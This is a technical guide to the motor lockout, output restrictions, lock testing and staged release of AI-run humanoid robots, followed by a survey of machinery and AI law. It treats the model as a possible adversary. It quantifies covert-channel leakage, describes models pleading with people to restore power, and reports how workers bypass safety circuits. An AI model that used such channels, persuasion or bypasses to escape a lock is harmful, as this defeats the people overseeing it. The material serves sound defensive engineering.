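| Tools | Requests to devices, websites or other robots | Nothing if the tools are live; some realism if they are harmless copies |

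Restricting the robot to a fixed list of messages caps how much information it can send. If the list has 16 messages, each choice carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so one message a minute carries at most 4 bits a minute. In a two-hour test, the robot could send 480 bits, about as much as 60 characters of plain text. Sending a 100-kilobyte camera image at that rate would take 139 days. By contrast, a console that shows 50 words every 90 seconds could carry roughly 1,600 bits a minute.

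The limit protects short secrets less well. A 128-bit key would fit into 32 minutes of messages, although someone would have to decode it. Keys and passwords should therefore stay off the model computer even at this setting. The data rate depends more on how often messages are sent than on how many are on the list. Doubling the list to 32 messages adds only one bit a minute, whereas sending a message every ten seconds raises the rate sixfold.

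The 4-bit figure doesn't include information that a message's timing can carry. A small relay device outside the model computer solves this by sending the current message once a minute on its own clock, whether or not the message has changed.

A low bit rate does little to limit a robot's influence on people. The plea that led 13 people to leave Nao on was a fixed message, and the robot outside the dormitories had only nine phrases. The wording of the permitted messages therefore matters as much as their number. The list can include messages that report a condition, such as "instruction received", "task refused" or "camera fault", but it should contain no requests, no expressions of feeling and nothing about the lock.

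If the model can send only fixed messages, testers don't get its explanations. For GPT-6 Astra's toaster refusals, for example, "task refused" would have hidden the reason, and an engineer might have wrongly concluded that the model would also refuse if the toaster were clearly unplugged.

The reviewed console lets engineers read the model's reasons again, so it is the natural choice for investigating an incident. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings support capping replies at about 50 words, and engineers can always ask a follow-up question. Copying the study's 92-second delay as well would limit them to about 39 replies an hour. That is tolerable when asking about one bad command but very slow for routine debugging, where the word cap alone may be enough. Short replies also help the reviewer, who would need more than a minute to read 294 words properly.

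Speech restricts the robot less than the console does, mainly because nobody can review a sentence before people hear it. There is little evidence that a voice is in itself more persuasive than text. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they cite research on political messages in which video had only a small advantage over text. Speech is appropriate when the test is about spoken instructions. Everyone in the room should then know that the robot is locked and that they must not act on its requests.

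Removing tools limits a study the most, because ER 2 moves a robot by calling a tool and, without any, can't issue the movement commands that engineers want to study. The best compromise is to use harmless copies of the tools, as in the realistic tests described earlier. A poor copy may reveal to the model that it is being tested, but for most purposes using copies is still far better than connecting a suspect model to real devices.

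A person should choose the setting before each trial and write it down. If the model outputs a request for a less restrictive setting during a trial, the team should finish or stop the trial before deciding. Otherwise, the model's output influences how tightly the team restricts it.

### When the model only outputs movement

A VLA model arguably needs none of these limits, because its output is a list of numbers for the joints and it can't plead, argue or search the web. With the motors locked, those numbers go to a recorder and have no other effect. According to Parada, some VLA models, such as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, don't need an internet connection.

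The objection is correct for a VLA model on its own, but many robots pair one with a model that talks and uses tools. Google DeepMind designed ER 2, for example, to pass movement to any VLA model, so an engineer testing the VLA model may leave ER 2 running beside it. In other systems, one general-purpose model does both jobs, as GPT-6 Astra did in the gripper trials described earlier.

Even if the VLA model can produce only joint commands, the computer it runs on may have Wi-Fi, a speaker and a dozen other programs, and an intruder could use any of them.

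The team should list every running program and open connection before deciding which limits to apply. If the list contains only a VLA model and its recorder, the "no output" setting doesn't limit the test, so the team may as well use it.

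## Checking the lock and restoring motion

A locked robot looks the same as one that is waiting for its next command, so someone has to verify that the lock works before anyone relies on it. Restoring motion needs as much care, because an arm can move as soon as its motors regain torque.

### Finding the right robot

In 2021, an engineer was programming robots at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. His team had disabled two that cut car parts from aluminium castings, but a third, which picked up and moved the parts, was still on. According to Fortune (2023), the engineer hadn't realised the third was on. Two witnesses told The Information that this robot went through its normal motions, pinned him against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm. A colleague pressed an emergency stop.

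Accounts of the injury differ. The report filed with regulators recorded an open wound on the engineer's left hand, according to The Independent's *Tesla engineer attacked by robot at company's Giga Texas factory, report says*. Two unnamed people provided the detail about the third robot, but the mistake is easy to make wherever several robots work together.

A lock check therefore starts by confirming the robot's identity. One person reads out the serial number on its body while another compares it with the number on the lock record. In a room of identical humanoids, they can also make the safety controller flash the robot's status lamp. They then list and lock every other machine that can reach where people will stand.

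Next, they go through the robot's energy sources. The example humanoid has only its battery, its charger and its own weight to deal with.

### Testing each part of the lock

One worthwhile test is to lock the robot, command a small movement and confirm that nothing happens. This can't show which part of the lock worked, because any one of the example robot's two STO channels and two contactors can keep the motors still. The robot could pass even if the other three had failed. It could also pass while a motor is producing torque, because a closed brake can hold the joint in place.

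The team should therefore test each part separately before applying the full lock. The robot sits in its cradle with its arms propped, everyone stays out of reach, and the model's command cable is unplugged so that only a test computer can send movements. The following sequence adapts the acceptance test in ABB's drive manual:

1. With motor power on, command each joint to move 1° and confirm that all 30 do. A joint that can't move anyway would pass every later test.
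2. Switch off STO channel A, leave B on, and repeat the commands. Every drive should report that it has lost A, no joint should move, and the motor current should be zero.
3. Restore A, clear the faults and confirm that the joints move again. Then do the same with channel B.
4. With both STO channels off, open one contactor at a time and measure the voltage at the drives. It should fall from 54 V to 5 V in about 24 seconds.
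5. Apply the full lock, remove the key, repeat the 1° commands and measure the voltage again. Cancel the commands afterwards so that none are waiting when power returns.
6. Write down the readings and software versions. Both people sign the record.

The drives' reports in step 2 are as important as the lack of movement. A drive that detects a mismatch between its inputs will normally not start, so a joint may stay still because of this fault detection rather than because the lock works. The team also needs a report from each drive, not just one light for the whole robot. Agilent's *Disabling and enabling the robot motors* describes a laboratory robot whose disable command works on the arm's joints but can't switch off the motor that raises and lowers the arm.

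Each channel has to stay off long enough during the test for the hardware to respond. The drive in Aerotech's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)* waits 450 to 550 ms before it cuts motor power, so that ordinary software can stop the axis smoothly. If the inputs come back on sooner, the hardware never acts and the test checks only the software. In normal use, a hand moving at 1 m/s could travel 55 cm during the delay if the software failed to brake it.

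Grippers may need a different lock. Aerotech's STO is not certified to prevent hazardous movement in brushed DC motors, which are common in small grippers. A brushed motor redirects the current through its windings as it turns, so a steady current from a failed drive can keep it spinning. The team should lock those motors by disconnecting their power supply.

Without a proper test procedure, people improvise. In *How to Fault the Robot Safely for Testing*, a thread on Universal Robots' user forum, one user admits to grabbing the moving arm to trigger a fault. Another suggests switching only one of a pair of safety inputs, which should produce a fault without anyone going near the arm.

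### How often to test, and signs of trouble

Some faults in an STO circuit show up only when the signal changes. SEW-Eurodrive's *Requirements for the operation of the STO safety sub-function* therefore requires a test at least every 12 months for performance level d and every three months for level e. Aerotech sets the same intervals but asks for a daily test at level e in category 4, the most fault-tolerant circuit design in ISO 13849-1. ABB cites a European recommendation to test level e circuits every month if they have electromechanical outputs, such as contactors.

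The example robot has contactors, so a month is the longest sensible interval between tests, even if nobody uses the lock. At the failure rate assumed earlier, the chance that a contactor is stuck closed at a random moment without anyone knowing is about 0.44% with yearly tests, 0.04% with monthly tests and 0.001% with daily tests. A team that runs a suspect model should do the full test on each day it uses the lock, and repeat it after a fall, a repair, an update or any change to the drive settings.

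Some readings can reveal a fault before the lock fails completely:

| Reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An STO input stays at 9 V when it should be off | A damaged cable or faulty output; Aerotech's drive needs 6 V or less |
| A drive reports a mismatch when both channels switch off together | One input is stuck or slow |
| The mismatch returns after a reset | Failing hardware; SEW-Eurodrive says to replace the drive or contact its service department |
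| A contactor that used to open in 15 ms takes 40 ms | Worn or sticking contacts |
| The voltage at the drives stops falling at 12 V | A charger or another supply is still feeding them |
| The voltage takes a minute to fall to 5 V | The drain resistor is failing |
| A joint is still but its motor draws current | A brake is holding back a live motor |

### Clearing old commands

A lock removes torque, but the motion controller may still hold up to a second of the model's actions. If it resumes those actions after the lock is released, a hand moving at 250 mm/s will travel up to 250 mm without any new command. On Aerotech's drive, motor power can return less than 1 ms after the STO inputs are restored, too fast for anyone to step back. Software normally keeps the axis from restarting by itself, but that software isn't safety-rated.

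Disabling the motors doesn't always cancel the command in progress. Agilent's robot finishes its current command first. The company tells users to stay out of the system when enabling the motors because the arm might move.

Commands can wait in the model's server, the message-passing software, the motion controller and the drives, so emptying one queue isn't enough. The team should first save any evidence it needs, then end the model's session so that new commands don't refill the queues. It should then restart the motion controller and check that the controller hasn't reloaded a saved movement from disk.

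Each new session should also have its own number, and the controller should reject commands from earlier sessions, which can arrive late because of network delays. This check is not part of the lock, because a hostile program could copy the new number.

The last check is to watch the drives' incoming targets for ten seconds while STO is still active. If any target changes, something is still sending commands.

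### Preventing a jolt

A joint can jump even when every queue is empty. A typical position controller works like a spring, pushing the joint towards its target with a torque that grows with the distance. Suppose an engineer moves the example robot's arm by 0.4 rad, or 23°, at the shoulder during the lockout. If the controller's stiffness is 100 N·m/rad, the joint will receive the full 0.4 × 100 = 40 N·m when torque returns. That is a force of about 67 N at a hand 60 cm away. With no damping or speed limit, a 4 kg arm could swing through its old position with the hand moving at about 3.5 m/s.

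Many controllers also have an integral term, which keeps growing while the joint is away from its target. With an integral gain of 20 N·m per radian per second, a 0.4 rad error adds 8 N·m every second. The total would reach a 100 N·m motor limit in 7.5 seconds, so after a ten-minute test the controller would be commanding full torque. Correcting the target doesn't remove the accumulated torque, so the team also has to reset the integral term.

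While the motors are still off, the team copies each joint's measured angle into its target, sets the integral term to zero and compares the two angles again. A remaining difference of 0.01 rad would produce only 1 N·m of torque.

The measured angles also have to be right. Some position sensors lose their count when they lose power, so someone should compare the readings with alignment marks on the joints. If a sensor is wrong by 0.4 rad, copying its reading into the target angle prevents a jolt, but every later movement will be off by the same angle.

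A humanoid's controller also has to account for the weight of the arms before anyone removes the props, or the arms will sag. The balance controller should start in a seated mode, because the legs may push as soon as they have torque if its target is still a standing posture.

### Deciding what permits a release

Before the first trial, the team should write down which results will allow the robot to move again and what work it may then do. For the example robot, the release sheet might require all of the following:

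- Every part of the lock passed its test.
- The model issued no unsafe command in 3,000 replay and simulation trials.
- It issued none in 60 live trials in which it tried to move.
- The network recorder shows no unexpected traffic.

Any unclear result counts as a failure. People who have already seen the results can easily find reasons to accept a near miss, and a persuasive model can supply more. Suppose the model issues an unsafe command and then outputs an explanation that glare hid a warning label. The trial still counts as a failure, and the robot stays locked. The explanation may well be true, and the team can test it by repeating the trial without the glare.

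Fixed criteria can be badly chosen. A criterion that is too strict keeps a good robot out of use and tempts people to work around the procedure. The team should be able to change the criteria, but only before a new set of trials and with approval from someone who hasn't been talking to the model.

### A release in stages

The release requires two people, who check the release sheet separately. The key holder decides whether the release can begin, and the operator controls the first movements.

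The reset button should be wired to the safety controller and placed outside the robot's reach, where the operator can see the whole robot. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless vehicle whose wheel ran over a worker's hand as he reached underneath for a safety switch.

On the example robot, turning the key to RUN doesn't restore power, because the stored stop is still in place. So the key holder can turn the key and walk away before the operator presses reset. The safety controller should reset the robot when the operator releases the reset button, so that a taped-down button can't trigger a reset.

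During the first movements, the operator uses a hold-to-run switch, which allows motion only while they hold it. Many such switches have three positions, so the robot stops if a startled operator either lets go or squeezes too hard. Like the reset button, the switch has to be wired to the safety controller, not the model computer.

| Stage | What happens | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Both people check the release sheet | Every criterion is met and both have signed |
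| Key | The key holder checks that the area is empty, turns the key to RUN and leaves | The drives still have no motor voltage |
| Reset | The operator presses and releases the reset button | Motor voltage returns and no joint moves for ten seconds |
| One joint | The operator gives a separate start command, holds the switch and moves one wrist by 5° | The wrist moves 5° and stops when the operator lets go; nothing else moves |
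| Reduced speed | Each limb moves at up to 250 mm/s with the switch held, first from the test computer and then under the model | The hand stops within 50 mm of letting go; the model issues no unsafe command |
| Standing | The robot stands with a slack safety strap | It stays up for two minutes without loading the strap |
| Normal work | The robot works at full speed, behind a barrier at first | No unsafe command or unexpected stop in the first half hour |

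If any stage fails, the key goes back to LOCK and the release starts again from the review. The 50 mm limit allows 0.2 seconds of travel at the maximum reduced speed, so a longer distance suggests a slow switch, a slow controller or weak braking.

### How people get hurt

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots. In 32 of them (78%), the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Of the 17 maintenance deaths for which the job was recorded, 12 happened while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Locking the machine can take longer than jobs like these.

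Layne describes a driverless forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. After the first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, the robot kept working and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. That is a good reason to have a second person present during the work as well as the release.

Layne's count may be incomplete because it depends on keywords in short written accounts. The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. But the accounts also became longer from 2011, so better reporting may explain part of the rise.

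Newer data cover injuries more fully. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio between 2001 and 2020, with the yearly number falling by 51%. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work. In 202 (28%) of the 724 cases where reviewers could tell whether the robot had power, it had none. They don't say how those injuries happened, but people can strain their backs lifting an unpowered robot or trip over one.

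*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and finger amputations were among the most common injuries in those accidents. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly resulted in broken legs and feet. None of these studies measures injuries per hour of work near a robot or separates robots run by large AI models from other robots, so they can't show how dangerous AI-run robots are.

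A lock also fails if people bypass it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, analysed 940 questionnaires from the German metalworking industry, about two-thirds of them from safety specialists and inspectors. Respondents estimated that people had bypassed just under 37% of the protective devices on machines, permanently or temporarily, and blamed this for almost a quarter of workplace accidents. The 37% is the respondents' estimate and does not come from inspections. A press release from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, gives it as a share of machines, but in the 2006 report it is a share of devices.

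A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. This figure doesn't establish an improvement, because the survey covered many industries and counted machines rather than individual guards. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%, but that doesn't prove bypassing has become more common, because a machine with five guards counts even if only one is bypassed. Most respondents (57.3%) thought bypassing had declined over the previous ten years.

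Troubleshooting was the most common reason for bypassing a safeguard, named by 63.3% of respondents. People often need to watch a machine move to find out what is wrong with it, and the same is true of engineers diagnosing a robot. The reduced-speed stage lets them do this safely, so it should be quick to reach. If reaching it takes half a day, someone will eventually bridge the STO inputs with wire instead.

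Managers and manufacturers can contribute to bypassing. Respondents whose managers tolerated it estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. About one in five respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff bypass a safeguard. Aerotech warns that its drives may come with a small circuit board that defeats STO and lets the system run at all times. An inspector should therefore check new robots for bypasses as well as old ones.

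### One session from lock to release

The following invented session shows how the steps work together. A humanoid robot has a new version of its model, which has completed 3,000 replay and simulation trials without an unsafe command. A technician repaired the robot's left wrist the day before. The team wants to run 60 live trials on the locked robot and then return it to work.

| Time | Step | Reading | Result |
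|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Identify the robot and its energy sources | Serial number matches; charger unplugged; strap taut; arms propped | Pass |
| 08:40 | Command 1° at each joint with power on | 30 of 30 joints move | Pass |
| 08:43 | Switch off STO channel A and repeat | 29 joints stay still; the left wrist moves | **Fail** |
| 08:45 | Turn the key to LOCK, padlock the motor disconnect and repair the wrist | 0.1 V at the drives after 60 seconds | Safe to touch |
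| 09:00 | Repeat the power-on test, then test channels A and B | 30 joints move with power on; none with either channel off | Pass |
| 09:10 | Open each contactor separately | 4.9 V after 24 seconds, both times | Pass |
| 09:15 | Apply the full lock, padlock the disconnect and repeat the 1° commands | 0.1 V after 60 seconds; no movement; no motor current | Pass |
| 09:20 | Run the live trials | 64 trials; the model tries to move in 60; no unsafe command | Pass |
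| 10:15 | Check the release sheet | Every criterion met; both people sign | Pass |
| 10:20 | Clear the queues | No commands waiting; targets steady for ten seconds | Pass |
| 10:25 | Reset the targets | Largest error falls from 0.40 to 0.004 rad | Pass |
| 10:30 | Remove the padlock and turn the key to RUN | 0.1 V at the drives | Pass |
| 10:32 | Press and release reset | 53.8 V; no joint moves | Pass |
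| 10:35 | Move one wrist with the switch held | 5.0°; stops when the operator lets go | Pass |
| 10:40 | Move each limb at 250 mm/s | Hand stops within 35 mm | Pass |
| 10:50 | Let the model do 20 tasks at reduced speed | No unsafe command | Pass |
| 11:15 | Stand the robot up with a slack strap | No load on the strap for two minutes | Pass |
| 11:20 | Work at full speed behind a barrier | No unsafe command or unexpected stop in 30 minutes | Release complete at 11:50 |

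The fault at 08:43 came from a bypass plug that the technician had left in the wrist drive after the repair. The plug kept both STO inputs at 24 V, so the drive never detected a mismatch. A test of only the full lock would have passed, because the open contactors would have kept the wrist still. The wrist would then have depended entirely on the contactors for the rest of the morning.

During one live trial, the model output a request to restore power to the arm so that it could finish the task. The operator saved the request in the log and went on to the next trial, because the release sheet had no place for such requests.

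The 0.40 rad error at 10:25 occurred because an engineer had moved the right arm closer to a bottle to test the model's grip. After the reset, the remaining error corresponded to only 0.4 N·m of torque.

The 60 live trials alone would support only a 5% upper limit on unsafe commands, so the release sheet also required the 3,000 earlier trials. The session took 3 hours and 20 minutes, including about 17 minutes lost to the bypass plug. Before the next session, someone should check every other robot the same technician has repaired.

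## What laws and standards require

A robot with locked motors and a running model falls under two sets of rules. Machinery law and safety standards govern motion, including how a machine stops and what may start it again. Newer rules on AI govern the model, and as of early December 2026 most were proposals or not yet in force. Neither set was written with this combination in mind, so an inspector has to work out which parts of each apply.

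### Stops and resets under ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the installation around it, including the gripper, the barriers and the task. ISO published new editions of both in 2025. Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. The American edition, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, followed in October. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though many buyers insist on them.

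Under Part 1, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so the motors lose power either way. A protective stop may leave them powered if a safety function monitors the joints and cuts the power when one moves. The American edition now calls this a "monitored standstill". A monitored standstill lets a worker load a part without waiting for the robot to restart, but it isn't a lockout.

The requirements for a manual reset come largely from ISO 13849-1, and the staged release described earlier follows them. A person deliberately operates a separate control from outside the danger area, and the robot moves only after a further start command. A reset icon on a screen that the model computer runs would meet these requirements poorly, because software could trigger it.

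ISO 10218 is much less specific about cybersecurity. Robot Today describes it as referring to "cybersecurity considerations" in anticipation of IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. The American edition goes a little further and classes cyber threats as safety risks that need an assessment. Most such assessments deal with attacks that start outside the machine, so an inspector should ask whether the maker has also assessed an attack from the robot's own model computer.

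The 2025 editions also replaced the idea of a "collaborative robot" with that of a "collaborative application". Safety now depends on the robot, the task and the workplace together, so the same robot needs a new assessment when it gets a different job. An assessment of a robot packing boxes, for example, won't cover testing a suspect model on that robot while it is locked. ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that need power to balance, such as humanoids, is still a draft.

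### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some sources still give the date as 14 January, which was in the original text before a correction. The regulation applies to machines that reach the EU market from 20 January. A robot sold earlier comes under the directive, which has similar rules on stopping but no specific section on tampering with software. The regulation exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in a laboratory. This exemption may cover a prototype that a team builds for itself, but not a humanoid bought from a catalogue.

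Under the safety requirements in Annex III, a machine must cut the energy supply to "the actuators concerned" after a normal stop. If the job requires leaving that supply on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop. Starting requires a deliberate action on a control meant for that purpose, and releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. These rules apply to the actuators and their controls, so the model's computer can stay on.

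Machines in automatic mode are an exception and may restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. A maker could rely on this exception for a robot that pauses when someone approaches and resumes afterwards, but not for a lockout.

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", is new and is the most useful part for a motor lock. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and must record any intervention in that software or its settings. Under a separate requirement, a log of interventions and safety-software versions must stay available for five years after each upload.

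In the example humanoid, a USB cable from the model computer to the safety controller's programming port would therefore be hard to defend. The maker would have to explain why a program on that computer could not use the cable to change the lock.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III is probably best read as covering a bad command from the robot's own model, because it applies to both accidental and intentional corruption and doesn't limit who or what causes it. A maker might object that the model is part of the machine. Another part of Annex III requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", and a robot's own model is not obviously a third party. No court has had a chance to decide, because the regulation doesn't yet apply.

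Annex III also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. It is unclear whether these rules cover a robot whose model changes only when it is updated, but a cautious maker would assume they do.

An outside body has to assess a machine if a self-evolving, machine-learning system performs one of its safety functions. A lock made of a key, relays and a simple safety controller doesn't trigger that requirement. Keeping the model out of the lock therefore makes approval easier, and it also makes the lock safer.

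### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk while they are in use. They must be able to disregard or override a system's output, intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

An actuator lockout overrides the model's movement commands very effectively, but it probably isn't enough on its own to provide the stop that Article 14 requires, because the model can still talk and use tools. Stopping only the model isn't enough either, because the leg motors would stay on. To show that the system can halt in a safe state, a maker needs a procedure that seats the robot, cuts its motor power and can then stop the model.

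An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Robot Today's comparison predates the amendment and gives the earlier date of August 2027 for products. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

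Under an agreement that EU negotiators announced in May 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission would instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through later legislation. Anyone who relies on this should check the current consolidated text of both laws, because a manufacturer's compliance file from early 2026 may follow the old arrangement.

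Article 14 could still apply to a robot because of how it is used. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants or monitoring employees. A robot that only moves boxes does neither, so Robot Today seems too broad in expecting most humanoids with autonomous decision-making to count as high-risk under the annex. The case for counting the robot as high-risk would be much stronger if it also rated the workers around it.

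### Proposals for shutting down a model

American lawmakers have concentrated on stopping models. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring large AI providers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026.

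The bill doesn't mention robots or motors, but its definition of an AI system includes hardware that uses AI to operate autonomously, so a robot could in principle qualify. The bill would apply only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million. The company would also have to offer the technology to others, through an online service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A small robot maker that rents a model wouldn't meet those conditions, although its model provider might.

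When writing the rules, the department would have to consider graduated measures, including "disabling or restricting a capability", which comes close to describing a lockout. A provider might use this measure to block the tool through which a reasoning model moves robots, while still letting the model answer questions. This software block on a distant server would not remove power from any motor, and a VLA model on the robot's own computer could keep working.

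After a serious incident, the department could order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. If such an order cut off the example humanoid's remote model mid-task, the robot's motors would still be on. The provider would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable", so people near the 70 kg robot could not rely on that notice for their safety. The robot needs its own response to losing the model, and the sitting routine used for a lost radio link would work.

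The order would also require the provider to preserve the model's telemetry and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The bill doesn't define telemetry, so the order may not cover the camera images that preceded a bad command, and a robotics team should keep its own copy of them.

The bill requires providers to report interference with a lawful shutdown within 15 days, unless it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". If a model tampered with a motor lock during a planned trial, the incident might therefore never appear in a government record, even if the same act in a warehouse would. That would make it harder for other teams to learn from the failure.

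California is considering similar powers. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials for recommendations by 16 November on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Independent organisations would regularly check that the switch worked. The order itself imposed no such duty, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

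The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named the four advisers and described the switch as one for "rogue frontier models". Under their recommendations, developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could order a shutdown itself if a developer refused to act.

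An order would take effect at once, before any court reviewed it, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That could allow an order that stops only a model's control of robots, but the power is for imminent catastrophic threats, and one robot with a dangerous arm is unlikely to count as one. The recommendations have no legal force. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

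*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for an AI kill switch leave unclear who would operate it and what it would shut off, questions that robot engineers would recognise. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly enough in an emergency. Officials might not know which building the system was running in, and backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after their grid connections failed. The paper also finds that current proposals settle who may order a shutdown but do not adequately address how to carry it out.

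A robot is easier to deal with, because people can see where it is and reach its motor supply.

### The state between

None of these laws, standards or proposals sets conditions for a robot whose motors are locked while its model keeps running. But some machinery rules permit this, and two come fairly close to describing it.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires a way to isolate a machine from all its energy sources, and a lock on the isolator if reconnecting the supply could endanger someone. It allows certain circuits to stay connected, for example to hold parts in place, to light the interior or "to protect information", but the maker must then take special steps to keep operators safe. Keeping an AI model on after an incident to preserve its context fits this wording well, although the drafters were probably thinking of a controller's memory.

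ISO 14118, a standard on preventing unexpected start-up, also describes ways to keep a machine still when full isolation doesn't suit the task. It supports using STO and contactors when nobody has to reach into the robot. In the United States, OSHA's lockout rule still applies once someone has to reach in.

These rules cover the motors but barely address the model's speech, its web access or the tools it can call. A robot could comply with all of them even while its model generates a spoken request for a passer-by to turn the key. Until a rule covers these functions, the team has to write its own conditions for safe mode and treat them as seriously as the legal ones.

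### China's humanoid standards

China has gone furthest in writing standards specifically for humanoids. In February 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a framework that Robot Today calls HEIS 2026. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users worked on it. Its six parts cover subjects from computing and limbs to ethics, and it includes a five-level scale for grading a robot's intelligence.

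The Chinese grade applies to the robot and stays with it from job to job, whereas ISO 10218 ties safety to a particular application. Robot Today warns that a grade from China has no standing in the American system. The grade would also be of little use to a lockout inspector, because a highly capable robot can have a very poor lock.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots and gave the public from 3 to 9 December to comment (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). Eight cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, cryptography and data recording. The ninth, on ethics, would require a one-touch control that turns off a robot's emotional mode and would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence. Unitree is among the companies helping to draft the ninth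 standard.

The emotional switch limits what a robot communicates but doesn't affect its motors, so it is almost the reverse of an actuator lockout. It could be a useful addition to a locked robot. A robot that can't plead or say it is scared should be easier to switch off, given how many people left Nao on after it did both. The switch wouldn't stop a robot from calmly asking for help with a "maintenance task".

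Two other parts of the proposal could complicate a lockout. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, including when they are locked and their speakers are unplugged. A permanent label might satisfy this rule, but the final text will have to make that clear. Robots would also have to delete stored data within set time limits, which could destroy evidence unless investigators copy it first.

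### Whether AI-driven robots need their own rules

Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that current standards no longer fit the robots they govern. ISO 10218 is written for robots that do predictable work in a cell, but a robot with a large AI model may do the same task differently each time. Legged robots can also fall or take recovery steps, which the standards for fixed arms and driverless trucks don't cover. He wants safety zones that grow and shrink as people and robots move. He would also let makers combine cheaper sensors and test the whole system, rather than buy expensive safety-rated parts. Sharif co-founded 3Laws, which sells software for this kind of safety, so he has a commercial interest in these changes.

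The argument for relying on existing law is that it applies without anyone having to predict what a model will do. A manufacturer must provide a way to cut power to the actuators, prevent unexpected starts and protect the safety software, whether the commands come from a 1990s program or a large AI model. The Machinery Regulation has already added rules on corruption of software and data and on self-changing behaviour. The EU chose to regulate AI in machines through machinery law, which suggests that its negotiators found this approach workable. A second set of rules would also add paperwork, and two authorities might reach different conclusions.

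Sharif is persuasive about robots that are moving among people. No fixed list of movements can describe what a general-purpose model might do with a kitchen knife, and a humanoid can't follow a rule that treats power loss as safe. The case for existing law is stronger when it comes to the lock. Sharif wants a predictable safety system underneath the AI, and a key switch with two contactors is about as predictable as such a system can be. His argument for cheaper sensors doesn't apply to the lock, which hardly needs any.

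Machinery law doesn't cover what a model may do while its body is locked, so new rules would be most useful there. A short requirement to list the open channels, test that the others are closed, and prevent the model from releasing the lock would cover most of this gap.

### What an inspector should request

An inspector can judge most locks by asking the maker for the ten items below. Rules such as section 1.1.9 directly support some of these requests. The loss-of-model test and the list of channels are good practice, but no current rule clearly requires them.

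| Evidence | What it should show | What isn't good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagram | Every supply to the drives, including the charger; the STO, contactor and brake wires; the separate supply for the model computer | A box marked "safety" with no wires |
| Failure-rate calculation | Every part of the stopping function, all the drives it relies on, and faults that could affect several parts at once | A certificate for one drive |
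| Write-path trace | Every route from the model computer to motor power, including updates and cloud accounts, and what blocks it | A list of the routes the designers intended |
| Software record | Current versions and settings of the drives and safety controller, with every change since delivery | The versions at delivery |
| Posture test | Film of the robot losing motor power in its parking posture, with its heaviest tool | Film of a stop with the motors still on |
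| Lock test record | A separate result for each STO channel and contactor, with voltages, date and serial number | "The robot did not move" |
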